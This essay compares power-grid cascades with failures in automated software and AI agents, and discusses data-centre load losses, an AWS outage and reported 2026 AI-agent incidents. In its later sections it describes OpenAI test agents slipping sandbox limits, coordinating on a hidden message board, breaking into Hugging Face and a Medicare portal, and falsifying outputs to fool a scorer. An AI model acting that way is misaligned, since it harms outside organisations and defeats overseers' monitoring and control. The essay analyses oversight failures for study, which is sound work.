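PJM reports another loss of data-centre load, of about 1,500 MW, on 17 February 2025 in the same part of Virginia as the 2024 event. Utility Dive cites a NERC figure of 1.8 GW for an event that month, which may be a different measurement of the same loss. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC counted two losses of data-centre load above 1,000 MW in 2025 and many more above 100 MW.

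The largest such event began at 07:56 on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took a 230-kV line in northern Virginia out of service. Data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power, which raised the voltage on the grid. The high voltage caused data centres using another 1,099 MW to switch too. Demand across PJM fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. PJM's operators cut the output of power plants and brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. NERC allows 30 minutes.

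The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, more than the total of roughly 3,800 MW that PJM and the local utility, Dominion, gave in August, or the nearly 3,900 MW that PJM (2026) gave later. Some of the first wave may have returned before the second left, but the published accounts do not explain the difference.

In terms of the branching model, each megawatt lost in the first wave led to the loss of another 0.37 MW (1,099 ÷ 2,970). A cascade with that ratio dies out after a total loss of about 1.6 times the initial loss. But the ratio is unlikely to stay fixed, because a larger initial loss would push the voltage higher, and more data centres might then reach the level at which they disconnect.

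As in Spain and Portugal in 2025, the danger is rising voltage, so load shedding would make it worse.

These losses also complicate the N-1 rule. Engineers checking whether the grid can survive the loss of one line in Virginia now have to include the demand that disappears with it. In July 2026, the lost demand was about three times the output of the Perry nuclear plant.

### Who should have coordinated the settings?

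The zone 3 relays of 2003 worked as their owners had set them, but together they spread the blackout. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in a personal capacity, makes a similar point about data centres in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. He argues that no individual setting was wrong, because switching to batteries does a data centre almost no harm, while a loss of power to the servers can do a great deal. But companies copied the same designs from site to site, so one disturbance could trigger thousands of devices at once. In Ohio in 2003, neglected tree clearance similarly exposed several power lines to the same kind of failure.

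The 2003 and 2024 events differ in two ways. In 2003, relays treated heavy load as a short circuit, whereas the data centres in 2024 responded to real short circuits that the utility's relays had already cleared. Losing lines in Ohio also overloaded the remaining lines, while losing data centres leaves the grid with too much power.

Savalia and PJM also disagree about why data centres disconnect. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said after the 2026 event that data centres are "too sensitive" and disconnect too early. Savalia attributes the 2024 event to poor coordination between the utility's reconnection attempts and the data centres' logic for counting voltage dips. Each explanation seems to fit the event it was offered for. In 2024, most of the load that stayed disconnected had remained connected through two dips and disconnected on the third. PJM's account of 2026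 describes a single fault rather than a series of dips, so sensitivity is the more likely explanation for that event.

The remedy is broadly the same as it was for relays after 2003: make equipment tolerate a defined disturbance before it disconnects, which engineers call ride-through. Savalia concedes that some existing data centres cannot do this and that others would need design changes that take years.

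### Rules that are still on the way

NERC first asked the industry for voluntary improvements. It found that companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads. On 4 May 2026, it issued a stronger Level 3 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). The alert lists seven "essential actions" for grid companies, such as collecting data centres' UPS settings and studying how much demand one fault could remove. Companies had to report their progress by 3 August but faced no penalty for inaction.

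In a July update, NERC (2026) explained the alert by pointing to load losses and oscillations that develop in seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses". AI training can cause oscillations because thousands of processors alternate between heavy calculation and exchanging results, which uses less power. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes this pattern and warns that the power swings could physically damage grid equipment if they matched certain frequencies at which it is vulnerable.

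Binding rules took longer:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 July 2026 | FERC orders NERC to file the first mandatory standards by the end of the year |
| 22 July 2026 | About 3,800 MW of data-centre load leaves the grid in Virginia |
| October 2026 | The draft standards pass their final industry ballot |
| November 2026 | NERC and PJM send separate proposals to FERC |
| 1 March 2027 | NERC's plan for further standards is due |

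The draft reliability standards that NERC (2026) released for comment cover studies and modelling, operational data and communications, and the coordination of protection settings. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that they would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. NERC's earlier draft criteria for registering such sites had set the minimums at 20 MW and 60 kV. A higher threshold spares smaller companies the paperwork, but a cluster of 40-MW sites with identical equipment could still disconnect at the same time.

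NERC's first standards do not set ride-through requirements, which PJM expects in 2027. FERC (2026) asked NERC for the plan due in March because it wants more standards after the first set. In the meantime, PJM filed its own proposed ride-through rules on 16 November, and Texas has had some in force since August. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) covers both November filings, which came about two years and four months after the 2024 event.

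### AI in the control room

Data centres affect the grid whether or not its operators use AI. There is much less public evidence about the operators' AI tools than about data centres' effects, and the tools with the longest track record have the least direct control over grid equipment.

| Use | Status | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand, wind and sunshine | Routine; utilities have used neural networks for demand since the 1990s | Informs the schedules for power plants, which staff can change |
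| Outage planning | Trials | Finds and summarises information for engineers |
| Sorting alarms | Older rule-based programs in use; newer machine-learning versions mostly on trial | Groups or ranks alarms for operators |
| Advising on switching | Mostly simulations | Suggests actions; people decide |

MIT Technology Review reported in July 2025 that California's grid operator was about to test Genie, a generative-AI program made by OATI, to analyse equipment outage reports that engineers had been searching by hand. A mistake in that analysis could still matter, because MISO's tools failed in 2003 due to wrong information about which lines were in service.

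*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest relevant to AI advice on switching. Programs competed to run a simulated grid, and each could warn a human operator when it had low confidence in its next actions. Each warning used up part of a limited budget that represented the operator's attention, so a program could not score well by warning all the time. The organisers did not expect fully autonomous programs to run real grids any time soon.

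Good figures on how far grid operators rely on such tools are scarce, so the best available evidence comes from other fields. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events, while those with a usually reliable aid responded to only 59% of the same events when the aid failed to point them out.

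If those rates held in a control room and an AI tool caught 95% of problems, the operator and tool together would catch about 98% (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.59), hardly more than an operator working without the tool. If the tool failed silently, the operator would catch 59%. Trained operators watching a real grid may do better than students, but FirstEnergy's operators also took the absence of alarms as a sign that nothing was wrong.

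### When two networks depend on each other

If grid operators come to rely on AI in data centres that themselves rely on the grid, a failure could in principle pass back and forth between the grid and the data centres. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues published the best-known model of this in 2010. As Valdez and colleagues explain, the model has two networks, and each point in one depends on a partner in the other. A point fails if its partner fails or if it loses its connection to the main body of its own network. Each round of failures in one network can therefore cause another round in the other.

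Suppose that both networks are very large and random, that each point has *k* connections on average, and that a share *p* of the first network survives the initial damage. Let *S* be the share that still works at the end. The chance that a point has at least one link to the working part of its own network is 1 − e^(−kS). In a single network, a point has to survive the damage and have such a link:

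S = p × (1 − e^(−kS))

With two dependent networks its partner needs a link as well, so the last factor appears twice:

S = p × (1 − e^(−kS))²

For *k* = 4, the equations give:

| Share that fails at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually, but one more percentage point of damage destroys the dependent pair completely. Valdez and colleagues suggest that a small intervention during the slow plateau before the collapse could stop it. Their model does not give the plateau's length in minutes, just as Spiewak and colleagues' simulations do not give the length of the latent period.

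In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) challenged the model. They argued that power does not spread through a grid the way failures spread in a simple network, and that a communication network also helps operators control a cascade. When they simulated a grid with both features, closer coupling between the two networks made it less vulnerable in all but the most extreme case. The benefit depended on limiting the ways a failure could cross from one network to the other.

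Writers often cite the 2003 blackout in Italy as a real example of two-way failure. Valdez and colleagues say that the loss of power disrupted communications, which sped up the grid's failure. This feedback can't explain why Italy's grid separated from its neighbours, because the separation came before the general loss of power. It could have mattered in the minutes that followed, or during restoration.

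Data centres fit Korkali and colleagues' account better than Buldyrev's, because backup power can keep the servers running when the grid has a fault. But the same protection can also disturb the grid, as it did in Virginia when data centres switched to backup power.

### Less warning, or better warning

The Virginia events had no slow phase on the grid itself. In 2024, operators had 16 seconds between the first dip and the main loss, and nothing on their screens showed that the loss was coming. The risk had existed as long as the settings had, so the time to catch it was before the fault, when engineers could have compared the data centres' counting logic with the line's reconnection schedule.

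Data centres may also leave operators with less margin on ordinary days. They use nearly the same amount of power all year, which makes it harder to keep the grid reliable in spring and autumn, according to PJM (2026). Utilities traditionally do much of their maintenance in those seasons. If utilities have to move some of that work into busier months, more equipment will be out of service when demand is high, as FirstEnergy's capacitors were in August 2003.

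Of NERC's seven actions, installing fault recorders at data centres would mainly help engineers after an event. Direct communication with the sites could help during an event that lasts minutes, and in controlling how the load returns. For an event that lasts seconds, only better studies and settings can help. Savalia says that planners in Texas who doubt a site's settings are told to assume it disconnects when voltage stays below 75% for 20 milliseconds, and does not reconnect. On that assumption, the whole loss of July 2024 would have come at the first dip, when in fact most of it came at the third. Operators could have learned about the size of the loss from a study using this assumption, but not about the problem with the reconnection attempts.

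AI tools could make a slow failure like the one in Ohio easier to see, depending on where they get their data. A program that sorted FirstEnergy's alarms would have had nothing to sort after 14:14, but one that read the measurements directly could have reported the falling voltage and the open breakers, because the measurements stayed accurate.

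## Where the comparison with AI agents and automated software holds, and where it fails

Researchers who study AI agents often use power blackouts to explain how one agent's failure might spread to others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists blackouts among its examples of network effects, in which the pattern of connections affects how the whole system behaves. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that AI is particularly prone to cascades because one underlying model can serve applications in many fields. *Looking Forward* (2025) cites research on cascading failures in power grids and warns that errors in one layer of an AI system may go undetected in the others.

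*From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) describes a hypothetical failure that spreads from software to the physical grid. AI agents trading in an electricity market overload the control software with bids, and the software then destabilises equipment that was not worn or broken.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an error could spread when one agent produces a wrong result and the next accepts it as valid and builds on it, often with larger consequences at each step. If each agent in a chain introduces an error 2% of the time and never catches one it receives, the result after ten agents is wrong about 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If each agent catches half the errors it receives, the error rate levels off at about 4% as the chain grows.

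Few of these works seem to draw on the Northeast blackout. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) discusses Italy's 2003 blackout instead. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) draws on the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading algorithms contributed to that crash, but they were not AI agents.

These comparisons make cascades among agents plausible, but we can't use them to estimate how much warning people would get. Records of real incidents are better evidence for that.

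### Three incidents

In October 2025, a fault in ordinary automation software, not AI, at the large cloud-computing provider Amazon Web Services disrupted many online services. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

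The times below come mainly from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia*, OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament.

| Stage | AWS | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First precursor | Unusual delays in one program just before the failure | 8 May, 64 days before the intrusion | The agent's failed attempt to get data from another agency |
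| First alarm | Immediate | 27 June | None at the time |
| Spread | New connections failed at once; other services failed over the following hours | More than 50 agents within hours; about 700 joined the attack by 13 July | One agent |
| Recognition | 50 minutes | 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began | By 12 August, 54 days after the access |
| Containment | First fault repaired after 2 hours 37 minutes; main disruption over after 14½ hours | Hugging Face ended the attack; OpenAI began its own containment on 20 July | Services Australia was working on repairs by 14 September |
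| Disclosure | Customers saw the failure immediately | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | To the government on 10 September; to the public two weeks later |

### How the AWS failure spread

The AWS failure began at 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October with a race condition, the kind of timing error that had frozen FirstEnergy's alarms. It affected DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. AWS had one program that drew up new address lists and three copies of another program that put them into use. The copies worked independently, so that one could carry on if another failed. Two of them, called A and B here, interfered with each other:

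1. Copy A checked that its list was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but met unusual delays.
2. Copy B applied a much newer list and then began deleting old ones.
3. Copy A, relying on its earlier check, wrote its old list over the new one.
4. Copy B deleted that old list, which was now in use. DynamoDB's address record was left empty.

The deletion also left the system in a state that none of the copies could repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand. FirstEnergy's standby server took on a fault that already existed, whereas the AWS fault came from a collision between copies and could not have happened with only one.

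Engineers identified the cause within 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 02:25. Other services had begun to fail by then, so more than four-fifths of the disruption was still to come.

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, tracks its physical machines through temporary registrations called leases. Many leases expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. When DynamoDB came back, so many machines needed new leases that attempts timed out before they could finish, and the retries added to the queue. AWS gives no figures, but an invented example shows the problem. Suppose 100,000 machines need a lease, the software handles 100 a second, and each attempt expires after five minutes. Only 30,000 attempts can finish in time (100 × 300). If the other 70,000 rejoin the queue and the software also spends time on expired attempts, it may stop making progress.

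AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. At 04:14 its engineers began limiting new requests and restarting the software a few machines at a time, and by 05:28 every physical machine had a lease again.

The next problem closely resembles the zone 3 relays of 2003. AWS uses load balancers to spread traffic over many servers, and automatic health checks to remove servers that stop responding. That morning, EC2 was starting new servers before their network settings had arrived, so some health checks failed even though the equipment was healthy. The system removed working capacity, returned it when the next check succeeded, and removed it again. Customers' connections failed where too little capacity was left to carry the traffic.

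Those errors began at 05:30, but AWS's monitoring did not detect the problem until 06:52. At 09:36 engineers switched off the automatic removal, which resolved the connection errors. AWS later planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer could remove in this way. NERC's 2004 relay test was a similar remedy.

The AWS incident had no slow phase that an operator could have used. The fault was already in the software, but the only precursor AWS describes came right before the failure. The order was also partly the reverse of 14 August 2003, because the fast phase came first. The main database became unreachable at once, and the trouble then spread from service to service over hours, which gave engineers time to limit that part of the damage.

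### Two months of signs before Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work in an isolated environment with no open access to the internet. OpenAI's technical report lists several signs of trouble before the intrusion into Hugging Face began on 11 July:

| Date | What happened | Days before the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
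| 8 May | An agent on a training task tried to get around the limits on its internet access | 64 |
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | About 46 |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to the test but advised that they did not need to stop it | 14 |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system and took it offline | 6 |
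| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests after adding restrictions | 4 |

By 8 July, agents had found another way to communicate and reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found in the agents' records. More than 50 agents posted on a shared message board within a few hours of its first message. About 1,200 used it between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of those took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

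Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. It had still not identified the attacker when it disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company linked its agents to the attack the next day.

The agents remained active after Hugging Face removed them from its systems. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI had described misuse of its own infrastructure continuing after 13 July.

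In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) concluded that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

### The Medicare portal, and the email nobody saw

Early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a portal run by another, Services Australia. The Australian government does not believe the agent accessed any personal information.

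OpenAI documented the access by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of training and test runs. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) puts the discovery on 11 August, and the time difference may explain the one-day gap. OpenAI waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia at 02:42 on 10 September.

The email went to an address for security tips from the public. Staff first saw it at 14:12 the next day, during a daily check of the inbox. They began testing the claim on Monday 14 September and confirmed the weakness on the 15th. The prime minister's office did not hear of it until nine days after the email arrived, according to Information Age.

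SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly announced the access on 24 September, Australian time. The access had happened more than three months earlier.

This incident involved one agent and no known spread, so it was not a cascade, but it shows how long an agent's actions can go unnoticed. It came 22 days before other agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on a larger scale. If OpenAI had found it within three weeks, its staff would have known before then that an agent could break into an outside organisation's systems.

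### Where the incidents resemble 14 August 2003

The resemblance is closest in how people at OpenAI interpreted what they saw. One team saw unauthorised internet access in May, and on-call staff knew about the message board in June. But OpenAI says when it dealt with the outage in early July, the board's existence and importance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Similarly, FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that servers had failed, while its operators thought their alarms were working.

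An outsider also noticed the Hugging Face attack before its source did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI named itself as the source. In between, on 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's inquiry closely resembles the response of FirstEnergy's operators, who heard about Sammis-Star from PJM and concluded that AEP had lost equipment.

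But outsiders are not a dependable safeguard. Services Australia apparently didn't know an agent had been in its portal until OpenAI told it. AEP could measure the load on lines it shared with FirstEnergy, whereas a website owner may have little reason to examine one unusual visit among many.

The comparison with FirstEnergy's failed alarms is weaker. OpenAI's monitoring had gaps, but it raised an alert two weeks before the intrusion. The on-call staff investigated, connected the alert to the right test and judged that the test could continue. A device that checks whether alarms are working would have helped FirstEnergy, but it would not have changed the OpenAI staff's decision. OpenAI seems to have had no alarm for the Medicare access, because it found that incident only by searching old records.

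Local rules helped spread the trouble at AWS, much as they did on the grid. Each health check worked as designed, but together the checks removed equipment that customers needed. The agents match the grid less closely. Each was trying to complete its assigned task, and together they carried out an attack that nobody at OpenAI had requested. However, a relay with a given setting always responds to the same reading in the same way, while agents that saw the same messages made different choices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a version of the investigators' summary, describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

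As in Ohio, the best opportunities to prevent harm came before the harm was visible. OpenAI received an alert on 5 July and took the affected system offline the same day, which shows that it could act quickly when it saw a reason to. Nobody outside the company had yet noticed anything wrong at Hugging Face. If OpenAI had kept the tests suspended until it understood how the agents were communicating, the attack of 11 July might not have happened.

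### What sets the speed and the boundaries

On a power grid, physical laws largely determine where a failure spreads and how fast. The speed of the AWS failure depended on settings that the system's designers chose, such as how long a lease lasted and how many requests the software accepted. AWS changed those settings during the incident.

AWS had also designed its systems to limit how far a failure could spread. The trouble was mostly confined to one region, virtual servers that were already running kept working, and some customers could use copies of their data elsewhere. But for about an hour and a half, customers around the world could not use one common type of login to run queries on Redshift, an AWS data service, because the software checked those logins in Virginia.

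Agents are hard to treat like failing power lines because they have no fixed speed of spread and no natural boundary. The growth of the message board illustrates this. If "a few hours" means four, the number of agents using it had to double about every 43 minutes to go from one to 50. At that rate, it would have passed 1,200 in a little over three more hours, but only about 1,200 agents had used the board by 13 July. The most likely limit was the number of agents OpenAI was running with access to the board.

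This also differed from a grid cascade. An agent that joined made joining easier for others by leaving information they could use, but it did not overload them or force them to join. The branching model's λ, the average number of further failures per failure, would be hard to define here because OpenAI was supplying new agents throughout.

Copying can spread a failure much faster than any physical process on a grid. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* cites research in which a single harmful image could infect up to a million agents in a number of steps that grows only logarithmically with the number of agents. If every infected agent passes the image to one new agent at each step, 20 steps are enough (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). Those steps could take seconds or weeks, depending on how often the agents communicate.

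### Agents keep trying

The most important difference is that agents pursue goals, so they may try to defeat a repair, which a fallen tree or an electric current does not do. OpenAI found agents misusing an internal system on 5 July, blocked the routes it knew about, and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had a new way to communicate. They were working on tasks that some of them believed were impossible to solve honestly, and OpenAI had given them a large amount of computation to use in trying.

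An agent may look for another route as soon as it meets a barrier, unlike electricity, which does not search for a way to reconnect a grid that has split into stable islands. A containment measure for agents therefore can't be judged only by whether it stops what they did last time.

An agent's goals can also make its records less trustworthy. FirstEnergy's measurements stayed accurate all afternoon, but in the Hugging Face case, more than 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained outputs that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsified outputs that investigators saw were all easy-to-notice tests. Most of the deception was aimed at the automatic scorer, and agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Still, a monitor that relies on an agent's own account of its actions is vulnerable to deliberate falsification, unlike a voltmeter.

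### Whether someone can simply switch it off

OpenAI could have stopped the test on 27 June without cutting off any customers. Operators in Ohio would have had to black out part of two cities, which, by the earlier calculation, was justified only if the risk of the larger blackout was above 2.4%. If a break-in at another company does 1,000 times as much harm as pausing a test, pausing is worthwhile once the risk of a break-in exceeds 0.1%.

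That is a strong reason to stop tests on weak evidence, but it applies only to agents that nobody depends on. AWS could not protect its customers by shutting down DynamoDB, because the loss of DynamoDB was the problem. An agent that helps run a hospital or a control room would be more like DynamoDB than like a test.

Shutting down an agent also requires someone with control over it. Hugging Face could remove the intruders from its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop the agents, and it did not yet know they were its own. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended. In the Medicare case, even an immediate shutdown after the discovery in August would have come too late, because the agent had already copied the data, and copied data cannot be reliably recalled the way power can be restored after a blackout.

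### How long harm can stay hidden

Most people in the affected area knew about the 14 August blackout within seconds because they lost power, so investigators only had to find out why it happened. By contrast, in the Medicare portal case, 83 days passed before the company responsible told the government that anything had happened.

Other cases suggest this was not a unique lapse. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs after the OpenAI incident and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public almost two months later, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

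Reporting deadlines can shorten only part of such a delay. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from the beginning of 2027. Fischer and Presta say that no agent break-in so far has clearly met the laws' narrow definition of a critical incident. Suppose one of the laws had covered the Medicare case and the deadline had run from 12 August:

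| Rule | Latest date for notice | Days saved, out of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 10 September | 0 |
| 15 days | 27 August | 14 |
| 72 hours | 15 August | 26 |

Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the incident, but better monitoring could have. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches its models in real time during tests. He said this had allowed it to tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours, Infobae reported.

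Governments are still working out what companies must disclose. On 10 November, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare incident. One asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), though Infobae reported the acceptance as a decision to make reporting compulsory. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no new duty and set no start date.

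The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, but the EU's AI Office considered the information insufficient and asked for more. Lawyers disagree about whether the rules cover tests of unreleased models. A Commission official argued that the rules can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. As of Hardwareluxx's report in October, the Commission had not found a violation.

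These incidents also have less independent evidence behind them than the 2003 blackout, which two governments investigated. METR and Redwood Research could examine only how the agents behaved, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and did not check OpenAI's report, so OpenAI is the only source for the dates of the earlier signs. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

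### Will there usually be a warning?

The incidents of 2026 give some support to the view that smaller failures will come before a disaster. OpenAI had 64 days of warning signs before the intrusion into Hugging Face, far longer than the hour between the first 345-kV failure in Ohio and the cascade. Agents also carried out smaller break-ins at more than one company. Agents usually have to take several steps they should not before they can cause serious harm, and each one may leave a record.

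But a record is useful as a warning only if someone can spot it in time. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. A monitor that wrongly flagged one run in a million would produce 1,000 false alarms for every billion runs, and staff who had worked through hundreds of them might well dismiss a real one. Nobody has published how many alerts like the one on 27 June turned out to be harmless, so it is hard to say how clear the signs looked at the time.

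Some experts expect people to have much less time to intervene. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes one who fears that agents will exploit weaknesses "faster than humans can intervene". A more hopeful comment in the survey was that proper controls on AI systems could limit coordinated cyberattacks. These are individual opinions, but the AWS failure shows that automated systems can fail without useful warning. An unusual delay in one program led to a complete loss of new connections, with no stage in between at which anyone could have stepped in.

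Warnings could also become rarer if many organisations use copies of the same model. Compare 1,000 systems in two situations:

| Situation | Expected failures | Chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Each system has its own 1% chance of failing | 10 | More than 99.9% |
| All share one flaw, with a 1% chance that something triggers it everywhere | 10 | 1% |

The average damage is the same. In the first case, people will almost certainly see a few isolated failures and can learn from them. In the second, there will probably be no failures, but if one system fails, all 1,000 fail together. Real systems fall between these cases, since even copies of one model do different work under different safeguards. For example, the agents that reached Hugging Face did not all behave alike.

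One of the investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That could be right if agents become better at hiding what they do. The falsified transcripts are a reason to take this possibility seriously, but they are weak evidence for it because the agents were mostly trying to fool a scoring program. The agent in the Medicare case didn't need to conceal anything. Nobody looked for almost eight weeks, although it had left enough evidence for OpenAI to find the case in August.
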